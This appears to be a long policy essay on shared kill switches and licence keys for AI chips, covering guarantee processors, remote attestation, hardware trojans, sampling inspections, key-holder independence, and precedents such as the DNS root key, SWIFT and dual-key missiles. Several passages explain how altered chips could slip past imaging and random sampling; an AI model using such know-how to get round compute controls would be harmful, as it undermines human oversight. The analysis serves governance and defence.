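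Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into larger chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. Writing for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) says the project publishes its test results with every release and that outside firms carry out formal verification, proving mathematically that a circuit has certain properties.

Tests and proofs can show that a design meets its specification, but the specification may contain a deliberate flaw. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006. Anyone could read the standard, but it relied on fixed numbers whose origin it did not properly explain. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a secret that let them predict the generator's output. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National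 Security Agency (NSA) kept such a secret. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Public review found the problem, but only after companies had built the generator into products.

Aarne and Petrie mention similar suspicions about DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s. The NSA changed the cipher's internal tables without explanation, and the changes turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was not yet publicly known. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an unexplained design choice reflects sabotage or secret expertise. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify every choice to experts from rival states, and they expect that very suspicious states might accept only a new design they had helped create. They consider this most important for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than software or circuit logic.

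### Whether the chip runs that code

A buyer who trusts the published firmware still has to know that the chip is running it. The standard check is remote attestation. When the chip starts, a small built-in mechanism computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes at all. The person checking the chip sends it a new random number so that, as with licences, nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, using a private key that the manufacturer gave to that chip alone, and sends them back. The checker then compares the hash with that of the published firmware.

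Engineers publish firmware as readable source code, while the chip stores the machine code that a compiler produces from it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that owners could compile updates themselves from the published source code. The fingerprints will match only if everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same machine code, which software projects have to arrange deliberately.

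The signature proves only that someone used a particular private key. The checker also has to know that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and usually relies on the manufacturer's list of keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. That would reduce reliance on the manufacturer, but the fingerprint is still only as trustworthy as the circuits that compute it, so attestation can't reveal a switch built into them.

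Open firmware would reveal a switch that arrived in a later firmware update. According to Petrie and Aarne, a firmware change might be enough to make existing AI chips require occasional authorisation from their manufacturer or a regulator. NVIDIA's statement that its GPUs have no kill switches therefore gives buyers no assurance about future firmware. An owner could refuse a suspicious update, but might then miss security fixes too.

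Google advertises a feature of OpenTitan called ownership transfer, which lets a device's owner control the update schedule without the manufacturer's signature. A governed chip could not give its owner this much control, because the owner could use it to remove the licence check. The key-holders would have to control updates instead, and the owner could inspect the firmware but not change it.

### Whether the silicon matches the design

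A laboratory compares a chip with its published design by stripping away the chip's layers, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and matching the images to the layout. This usually destroys the chip, so a buyer can't check the chips it will use. *Design for Assurance* (2023) estimates that reverse-engineering a modern chip with billions of transistors may take years.

A separate guarantee processor would be much easier to examine than a whole AI chip. The complete Caliptra system has about 1.64 million logic gates, according to Bryankel. At four transistors per simple gate, that is fewer than 7 million transistors, not counting memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Building the processor into the AI chip would make it harder for the owner to tamper with, but Petrie and Aarne point out that deep integration would also make outside audits harder.

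Imaging becomes less reliable as circuits shrink. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues), one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations, and a second team looked for the changes in images of the manufactured chips. The second team missed changes only in the 28-nanometre chip, but leading AI chips are several generations smaller. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) finds that some standard components with different functions look the same in such images, and recommends keeping those components out of security-critical designs.

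An open guarantee processor could follow that recommendation publicly. If it were a separate chip, it might not need the newest manufacturing process, so its designers could choose an older one that laboratories can image reliably.

Hardening a chip's layout doesn't replace inspection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against later alterations. Three specialists found weaknesses even in highly optimised layouts.

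Aarne and Petrie also propose monitoring the factory with cameras and staff from each major bloc. They would lock production machines to the approved design, so that changing it required authorisation from an international representative. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and the overseers would randomly assign the processors to laboratories. Anyone trying to slip in altered devices would have to defeat several of these checks at once.

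### What sampling can catch

The last check is a close examination of randomly chosen finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest a sample of about one in 1,000. If *p* is the share of devices that inspectors examine and a batch contains *n* altered ones, the chance of examining at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If inspectors examine each device with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance that they examine none of the 1,000 altered devices is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, so they have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With only 100 altered devices, that chance falls to about 10%. Aarne and Petrie give the correct 63%, but they mislabel the formula in a footnote as the chance that inspectors sample none of the altered devices.

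They also suggest saving money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If laboratories imaged one sampled device in ten, only one in 10,000 devices overall would get the full examination.

| Altered devices | Chance of examining at least one, if inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Same chance, if they examine 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
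| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are fairly encouraging for a buyer who fears a hidden kill switch. To be able to stop all 100,000 of state B's chips in the earlier example, the maker would have to alter every one, and even the smaller sample would almost certainly include an altered chip. A maker that altered only 100 would probably escape the sample, but Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices to customers at random, so the maker couldn't direct those 100 to one ministry.

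Sampling does less to stop an owner who wants to break the rules, because the owner may need to alter only a few devices. Aarne and Petrie note that a single altered device might be enough to smuggle a powerful AI model out of the system.

The table assumes that a laboratory always recognises an alteration in a device it examines. If the laboratory has only a 50% chance of recognising it, the effective sampling rate halves. If the alteration is invisible in the images, even examining every device would not reveal it. Better imaging may therefore matter more than a larger sample. The inspectors also have to choose the devices themselves, because a maker that chose the samples could supply unaltered ones.

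### Processors from rival blocs

States that don't trust the inspections could try to make the hardware less dependent on any one manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each design and produce a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one bloc had secretly built its processor to let forbidden work through, the other processor would block it. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

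The circuit that compares the outputs would need an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose placing one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc building each. They think the extra cost might be tolerable if the security hardware went from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

This design prevents either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but it makes stopping chips easier. Because both processors must agree, either bloc could lock a device by making its own processor produce a wrong output. In the terms used for key-holders, the blocking group is one. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that adding processors may increase the risk of a single compromised one sabotaging the chip. They also describe a version in which three processors decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single processor could stop the chip by disagreeing. That version would protect against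 both blocs only if a manufacturer independent of them made the third processor.

Another proposal is for each bloc to build the hardware that governs the other's chips. Each would then have good reason to make the other's enclosure hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie find this promising for the enclosure but probably not feasible for the guarantee processor. Bloc A could create the hidden second switch that bloc B fears by putting a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism, which would let A restrict B's chips in ways B had not expected.

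Their doubt should extend to any enclosure that can destroy its contents. They expect that keeping the bloc that designed an enclosure away from the chips would address many concerns about backdoors. That is plausible if the enclosure only reveals tampering. But if it has a self-destruct mechanism, B's data centre would contain a device built by A that could ruin the chip.

### The rest of the AI chip

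Most of the circuitry that could hide a switch lies outside the guarantee processor, in an AI chip whose design is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in treating the AI chip as a black box, because a guarantee processor that controls everything going in and out can enforce many rules without the manufacturer disclosing how the chip works. This helps states that want to restrain the chip's owner, but not an owner who fears the manufacturer, because the black box could contain an off switch.

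A second switch could be hidden in many places. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, and Petrie and Aarne cite a description of one of them, the GPU System Processor, as having full access to everything in the GPU. The network controller and the circuits that manage the server also run their own firmware, and the parts on a single board may come from several companies.

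Adding an open block to a chip doesn't make the rest of the chip open. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the devices Caliptra is meant for, and Nvidia sits on the project's technical committee with AMD, Google and Microsoft. But by the transistor count above, a Caliptra block would make up less than 0.01% of a chip the size of an H100, so even a perfect audit of the block would leave almost all of the chip unexamined.

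Owners can defend against a hidden switch without inspecting the chip by blocking the stop signal. A research laboratory could run its chips on a network with no outside connection, so a switch that depended on a remote command would never receive it. A cloud company serving customers over the internet can't isolate its chips this way. The guarantee processor could filter incoming messages, but it would have to recognise an undisclosed command. Isolation also doesn't protect against a switch that needs no message, such as one triggered by a hidden expiry date.

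The more direct solution is to open the AI chip to inspection. Petrie and colleagues want companies to publish the designs of their existing security modules, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor. They would also want manufacturers to share design documents and source code with experts from the other side if states later decided to rely on existing hardware for a treaty. Laboratories would then take sampled components apart and compare them with the documents. Nvidia would have to show valuable trade secrets to Chinese engineers while Washington was still restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Without some disclosure of this kind, however, an outside laboratory has no complete design to compare the chip with.

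A state that would have bought the same chips anyway faces no added risk of a hidden switch, since ordinary GPUs could contain one too. But a state that gives up its own chip production because it trusts the shared key becomes more dependent on hardware it can't check.

### How ready the safeguards are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The ratings below are the most relevant to a shared kill switch.

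| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial technology | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Checks by a FlexHEG guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |

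The top rating covers inspectors visiting data centres, factories and storage sites, but it doesn't mean they can reliably find a hidden switch in a chip. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest levels of assurance include destructive testing of hardware and monitoring for active deception. Its creators considered those levels not yet feasible.

Cryptographers understand threshold signatures well, but Ansari's "speculative" rating for joint control applies to a complete system for approving training runs. No prototype of such a system exists, and nobody has settled who would sign or what would happen if a signer failed to respond.

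"Requires R&D" seems a fair description of FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is far from a tamper-proof processor that rival states would trust. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a related mechanism, which counts a chip's calculations, and that it would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

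### Who can do the checking

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips, because altering one design or production line can affect every chip made with it. Detecting such changes takes chip-design experts and specialised laboratories, which many states lack. Even the OpenTitan evaluation relied on close work with the chip's designers. Fraunhofer AISEC carried it out with Google, the manufacturer Nuvoton and lowRISC, the non-profit that supports the project.

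A state without such a laboratory has to trust someone else's inspection. A share of the key doesn't help, because it gives the state a say over licences but no knowledge of what is inside the chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, several member states or both test the guarantee processors, and that security researchers also receive randomly chosen devices. A small state could go further by picking samples from its own deliveries and sending them to laboratories in two rival countries. Both laboratories would report a chip with a hidden switch as clean only if each had either missed the switch or concealed it.

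Rivalry between the laboratories' governments makes collusion less likely, but it doesn't guarantee honest reporting. An intelligence agency that found a hidden switch in a rival's chips might learn how to use it and tell nobody.

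## Which states hold the key shares, and under whose law

Even if inspectors could show that AI chips contained no hidden switch, a shared key would protect the chips' owners only if the key-holders decided independently. The argument for sharing assumes this in Premise 4. A chip can verify that enough states signed a licence, but not whether they signed freely or why a signature is missing.

### What makes a key-holder independent

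A key-holder is independent if it can refuse to sign without suffering a punishment it considers unacceptable. The punishment might be a tariff, the end of a military guarantee or a cut in the supply of new chips. Refusing a powerful state nearly always brings some harm, and a holder that can tolerate the harm still counts as independent. When chips need licences that expire, a holder must also be able to sign when a powerful state tells it not to, because a state that wants to stop a rival's chips will press the other holders to withhold their signatures.

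In the five-state example, any three of A, B, C, D and E can sign. Suppose that C and D belong to A's alliance and rely on A's army to deter an invasion. A holds only one of the five shares, but in practice it controls three, which is enough to license any project it likes and to stop B's chips by refusing to sign. B and E have two shares between them and can do neither. The treaty has in effect given A sole control of the key, which B would never have agreed to.

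Changing the number of signatures doesn't solve this.

| Signatures needed | Can A's bloc of three run chips alone? | Can it stop chips alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No, because B and E can sign together |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes, and so can any single state |

To protect itself in both directions, B would need two more key-holders from outside A's bloc and a rule requiring four of the seven to sign. Adding two more of A's allies instead would leave B worse off, even though the treaty would also have seven key-holders and look more international.

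Dependence is usually a matter of degree. Suppose A needs two of C, D and E to help it stop B's chips, and each has a 50% chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide separately, A succeeds half the time. If each has only a 10% chance of giving in, A's chance falls to about 3%. But if a threat that sways one state would sway all three, A's chance is 10%, the same as if it needed only one state's help.

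Allies sometimes refuse each other, so counting every alliance as a single vote would be too crude. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, although Turkey was a NATO member and Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. B can better judge each of the other holders by what happened the last time that holder refused A something A badly wanted.

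### A few vetoes or many votes

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of choosing the holders. A few powerful states could each have a veto over changes to the rules, or many states could vote, with a majority or supermajority deciding. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for itself.

Aarne and Petrie focus on vetoes because they expect major states to insist on protection from a majority that might throttle their chips. The majority might do so over a political quarrel unrelated to AI, or to force the leading developer to share its technology. A state with that much to lose would hold out for enough votes to block a rule by itself, which amounts to a veto.

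Aarne and Petrie mention letting several representatives from each state vote separately, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote the same way. The Clipper chip had the same weakness, because the two agencies that shared its keys answered to the same government.

One argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state is that it can stop that state from using AI to dominate the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would one day be overruled. That seems unlikely to persuade the United States or China, because both can guess which states those would be.

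If only major states have vetoes, small ones have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a bloc of small states act as one approver, with a veto equal to China's. The bloc would need its own voting rule. If it had 40 members and signed by simple majority, 20 refusals would block its signature. A major state that could sway 20 members would gain nothing when a rule needs everyone's signature, because it already has a veto. But when a majority of approvers can extend the current rules, it could withhold two signatures instead of one. The shared veto also would not protect a single small state if most of the other 39 were willing to let its chips stop.

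The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a much smaller group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes the institute's draft treaty, which would create an Executive Council with only two initial members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later.

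The treaty would rely mainly on inspections and legal bans rather than a shared key, but it shows a trade-off between independence and representation. Washington and Beijing are about as independent of each other as two governments can be, so a council of two satisfies premise 4 better than almost any larger group would, but it excludes every other state. Adding weaker states makes the group more representative, but a stronger state may be able to command their shares.

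*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a quorum of representatives should approve updates, perhaps through a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An international office could give the representatives expert staff and a settled procedure, but not independence from the governments that appointed them.

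### The internet's root key

The closest working example of a jointly guarded key is the one that secures the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top of the system is the root zone, a list of every top-level domain, such as .com or Russia's .ru, and of the servers responsible for each. Digital signatures let other computers check that the list is genuine, and all of them depend on one root key. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, is responsible for the system, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does the technical work under the name IANA.

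IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires at least three of seven "crypto officers" to help activate the device that holds the root key. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, an American company that also helps run the root zone. Each of the two facilities has seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current 14, who come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and Chile. Only one is American. ICANN normally holds four signing ceremonies a year and streams them online.

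Counting keys makes this arrangement look more independent than it is, because the officers don't hold pieces of the root key. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, each officer looks after the key to a safety deposit box, which contains smart cards that activate the signing device. The policy requires each facility to store everything needed to use the root key, so a government that seized the building could use it once a locksmith had opened the boxes.

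Both buildings are in the United States. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) took place in El Segundo, California, in February, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) in Culpeper, Virginia, in April. The US government ended its formal supervision of the root zone in 2016. But ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016), which took effect at the same time, required the operator to be a wholly US-owned Californian corporation with its primary operations and systems in the United States. ICANN has since amended the contract, but the facilities haven't moved.

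The pandemic showed how little the system physically depends on the officers. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that in April 2020, when the officers couldn't travel, they passed their credentials to different ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. Seven people carried out the ceremony on site while the officers took part remotely, producing nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. ICANN's board approved the change in advance and anyone could watch, so this was a sensible response to an emergency, but it gave one organisation both the signing device and the means of activating it.

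Michaelson (2025), an Australian who is one of the officers, praised the staff in *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”* but asked ICANN to consider a facility outside the United States, and suggested Geneva and Singapore. Michaelson also pointed out that American visa restrictions could keep a quorum of officers from attending. The review's four final recommendations, listed by Heineman and Koch (2025) in *IANA Naming Function Review 2*, cover technical policy, publication of the amended contract and the timing of reviews, but not the location of the facilities. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* records that the board approved all four in September 2025.

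The officers also have no say over what the root zone contains. The root key signs only a second key, which Verisign uses to sign the zone every day (Wessels 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*). If the officers refused to attend, the existing signatures would eventually expire and lookups would fail for everyone whose systems check them. Like a common chip licence, the root key can't be used to single anyone out. Removing one country would mean editing the root zone, which doesn't require any officer's card.

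Ukraine asked for that in February 2022, days after the Russian invasion. Its deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN asking it to revoke .ru and other Russian domains, help cancel the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused, saying that ICANN's policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. He added that independent operators maintained the root servers and third parties issued the certificates, although ICANN itself runs one of the root servers. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces Fedorov's letter and Marby's reply.

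ICANN's refusal to act against Russia at Ukraine's request is real evidence in favour of shared institutions. ICANN kept to its narrow technical role even though Russia had just invaded Ukraine and many people would have supported an exception. But Ukraine had no way to punish ICANN for refusing, so the refusal shows that ICANN is independent of Ukraine, not what it would do if the US government gave it a legal order.

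The example of the root key is a reason to adopt public procedures and a narrow remit. It is also a reason not to keep the whole key in one country and have foreign officers travel to it. States sharing a chip key could instead use a threshold signature and each keep their share on their own territory, so that no government could seize the whole key in one raid.

### SWIFT and the power to punish

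Spreading a system's ownership across many countries may not help if one of them can punish the owners. SWIFT carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions in over 200 countries and territories, and a bank without access to it has great difficulty making international payments. It is a cooperative owned by its member banks, and it operates under Belgian law. The central banks of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, oversee it jointly, with Belgium's in the lead. American banks hold only a small minority of its board seats.

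In early 2012 the US Congress was preparing to sanction SWIFT and its directors if they kept serving blacklisted Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. The banks began to reconnect in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

One could read the 2012 cut-off as joint custody working as intended, since SWIFT's home jurisdiction had agreed to it. The 2018 cut-off is much harder to read that way. The United States left the nuclear agreement in May of that year and restored its sanctions. The EU objected and in August extended a law forbidding European companies to comply with them. The US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions. In November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and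 said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but did not mention American sanctions as the reason.

Washington had leverage over SWIFT because SWIFT's members need access to dollars and its directors have assets and careers that American sanctions could damage. It had not needed a majority of SWIFT's shares, a vote among the central banks or a change in Belgian law. By the definition above, SWIFT was not independent, however widely its members shared ownership.

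The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used SWIFT as a central case in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where most others already have. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal power over the hub and government agencies able to use that power. It can cut an opponent off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The United States had also used SWIFT for surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT's American data centre.

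A body that licensed the world's AI chips would be a hub of this kind. The kill-switch debate is mostly about the chokepoint, but individual licences also create a panopticon, because the signers can learn how many chips each owner is running and when. Sharing the key could let five governments see those records instead of one. A common weekly licence would reveal far less, because nobody would have to apply for it.

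SWIFT is strong evidence against giving key shares to companies, banks or states that depend on access to the American financial system. It is weaker evidence against giving them to rival powers. Washington could threaten a banker in Brussels much more easily than it could threaten Beijing, and cutting off a chip owner under a split key would take several refusals instead of one company's decision. But a jointly run licensing office would still have staff, contractors and servers, and a state that could sanction or seize them would have some of the power Washington had over SWIFT.

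### Dual-key missiles

States themselves held the keys to NATO's "dual-key" missiles, and one key belonged to the host country. From 1958 the United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles. British crews operated them, but American law required the warheads to stay in American custody. A launch needed one key from a British officer and another from an American officer, and the two governments had agreed to decide jointly. The United States later placed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey on similar terms.

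This is the most encouraging of the three precedents. For about five years, two governments shared physical control of a nuclear weapon, and each could prevent the other from firing it. The arrangement worked without a world government or merged armed forces. However, the two governments were close allies, and a chip agreement would have to include rivals.

When one side refused to turn its key, however, the missile stayed on the ground. If two states both had to sign each renewal of a chip licence, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. The missile precedent is therefore a much better fit for approving new rules, where a refusal leaves the old rules in place, than for renewing licences.

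The United States also controlled much that the hosts' keys did not cover. It had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without asking Turkey. Turkey's key could prevent a launch of the Jupiter missiles on its soil, but not their removal. In October 1962, as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that the missiles would be removed, without first consulting the Turkish government. They were gone by the following spring.

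A second key did not always provide strong protection either. In 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, in one case with a single young American soldier guarding the plane. Kennedy later ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a warhead would not work without a code even if someone overpowered the guard. This supports splitting a key mathematically, because an ally can't get past a threshold signature by overpowering a guard.

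When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, many people wanted Britain to hold a key that could block their launch. Margaret Thatcher's government would have had to buy the missiles to get one, and it relied instead on an American promise that the two countries would decide jointly. Politicians who trust an ally may find a physical veto too expensive, but it matters most to states that don't trust each other, and they should expect to pay for it.

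### Citizens, companies and states outside the agreement

All of these arrangements give states some protection against one another. But suppose all five key-holders dislike encrypted messaging and adopt a rule that makes AI chips refuse to run services that offer it. Every holder is independent and signs voluntarily, and none has a reason to use a veto. Premise 4 can therefore be completely true without giving the users of those services any protection.

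Aarne and Petrie recognise that requiring each chip to have a licence from the government of the country where it operates would give that government substantially more power over individual users. They also describe a less selective tool, region locking, in which a chip stops unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved server. Whoever runs the server can decide where chips work but can't single out a newspaper's chips from its neighbours', although the government could still cut off the whole city.

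Even if a company could get its licences from another state, its buildings and employees would still be in its home country, where the government can send the police.

Aarne and Petrie's most direct safeguard is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip that could confirm it was in a small cluster with a slow enough network would run any computation, whatever rules the states later adopted. Approved workloads, such as running a model already found to be safe, could also become permanently legal. The limit on cluster size would roughly match the computing power that criminals could get anyway, so the exemption should add little danger. It would protect a researcher with a small model, but not a company that needs a data centre. Aarne and Petrie expect the ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions.

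Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. Leaving updates optional would have roughly this effect, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would guard against future governments with worse intentions, but it would also prevent the states from restricting a danger they discovered later. If updates were optional, owners could also decline a security fix that closed a loophole. Aarne and Petrie also suggest writing limits on the system into national laws or constitutions, which would help mainly in countries whose courts can overrule the government.

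States outside the agreement have even less protection, because some proposals would deliberately pressure them to follow rules they had no part in writing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a possible licensing system that would encourage compliance by limiting access to large-scale computing to certified developers from participating countries. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would offer states subsidised access to advanced models in exchange for not developing their own. Scher and colleagues would offer benefits first and impose economic sanctions where necessary. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

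Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates openings for authoritarian abuse, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of one to ten people. Anyone who thinks this could happen soon has a serious reason to accept the risk of abuse, but the argument doesn't reduce that risk. One of their proposed safeguards, multilateral control, helps citizens only when at least one of the other governments objects to what their own government is doing.

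Citizens and companies would need a quick way to challenge a refusal themselves. Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank on the EU's sanctions list in 2012, persuaded the EU's General Court in January 2013 that the evidence against it was inadequate. The EU's governments appealed and did not lose until February 2016. A company whose chips stopped within a week would be bankrupt long before such a judgment, so a right of appeal would help little unless its licences continued while the court decided. This rule would have to exclude emergencies, because otherwise a reckless laboratory could finish its training run during the appeal.

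## Who makes the chips, and who can leave the agreement

Key-holders, however independent, can only decide what happens to chips that already exist, while other people decide who gets new ones. Premise 5 of the argument for sharing the keys is that no party has another means of controlling computing comparable to the switch. Control of chip production is the most obvious possible exception.

### From design to finished chip

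Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but usually own no factories. A chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can produce it. The wafers yield logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data quickly, these dies would be idle much of the time. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

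| Stage | Main suppliers for leading chips | China's own suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (United States) | Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and others |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in production |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), followed by Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC |
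| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Several smaller firms |

Logic wafers, packaging and memory have all been scarce since 2023, according to *AI Chip Components*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Logic has the most slack. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers in the table used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's type of packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If logic ran short, they could outbid phone makers for time in the fabs, but they have almost no one to outbid for memory or packaging because they already buy nearly all of it.

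### Blocking production and producing alone

Several states can stop the production of leading AI chips by refusing to take part, but none can produce the chips alone, because none has its own supplier at every stage.

Where a stage of the supply chain has only one supplier, that supplier can block it alone, just as any one signer can block a licence that everyone must sign. Taiwan could stop most leading-edge fabrication and packaging. The Netherlands could stop sales of EUV machines, although fabs would keep the ones they have. South Korea could hold back most of the memory, and Micron couldn't quickly make up the difference.

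The United States can also block stages of chip production that happen in other countries. TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out. The legal blog Law in Action explains that the American "foreign direct product rule" lets Washington regulate the sale of foreign-made goods that incorporate American technology, software or equipment. Washington has used this rule since 2022 to restrict what TSMC may sell to China.

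But the United States couldn't make leading chips by itself. TSMC's factory in Arizona uses Dutch machines, and most HBM comes from Korean companies. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

China has come closest to making AI chips on its own, largely because American restrictions left it little choice. It has suppliers for everything in the table except EUV machines, and SMIC uses older lithography machines instead, many of them also from ASML. The resulting chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's, but China can make them without Washington's permission. China also has some power to block other countries' production, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which some chipmaking equipment needs.

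### Unequal exit

Aarne and Petrie concede that a state that can make its own chips could gradually abandon a FlexHEG agreement by going back to making AI chips without the security processor. The shared key can't prevent this, because a chip that isn't built to check signatures works without the key.

The key also can't enforce the decision about which new chips must carry the security processor. That decision is only a promise between governments. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate it continually and acknowledge that no mechanism would stop a chip-making state from ignoring it.

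In the five-state example, A makes B's 25,000 replacement chips each year. Suppose A also makes 25,000 a year for itself, to maintain its own stock of 100,000 governed chips. If A leaves and the other four refuse to sign its licences, all of A's governed chips stop working within one licence period. But A can still make 50,000 chips a year and no longer sends any to B, so it can replace its whole stock with ungoverned chips in two years. If B left, it would lose its chips just as fast and have no way to replace them.

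Even A would therefore lose a lot by leaving, because it would have to start again with no computing power. It could avoid most of that loss by secretly building ungoverned chips before it left, or by keeping old ones that never had a switch. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States would therefore probably enter an agreement with by far the largest stock of ungoverned chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of such chips and hope that owners would return some of them for refitting. A state that hid its old chips from the census could leave even if it had no chip factories, but it could rely on those chips only until they wore out.

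Under a FlexHEG agreement, A's former partners would have trouble leaving after A did. Their chips would still enforce the old limits, and A could veto any update that lifted them while training whatever it liked on its new chips. The chips would need to include, from the start, a way to remove a departing state's vote, because adding one later would also require A's signature.

The same key arrangement therefore constrains A much less than B. Each has one vote in a dispute over a new rule, but only A can credibly threaten to leave if it doesn't get its way.

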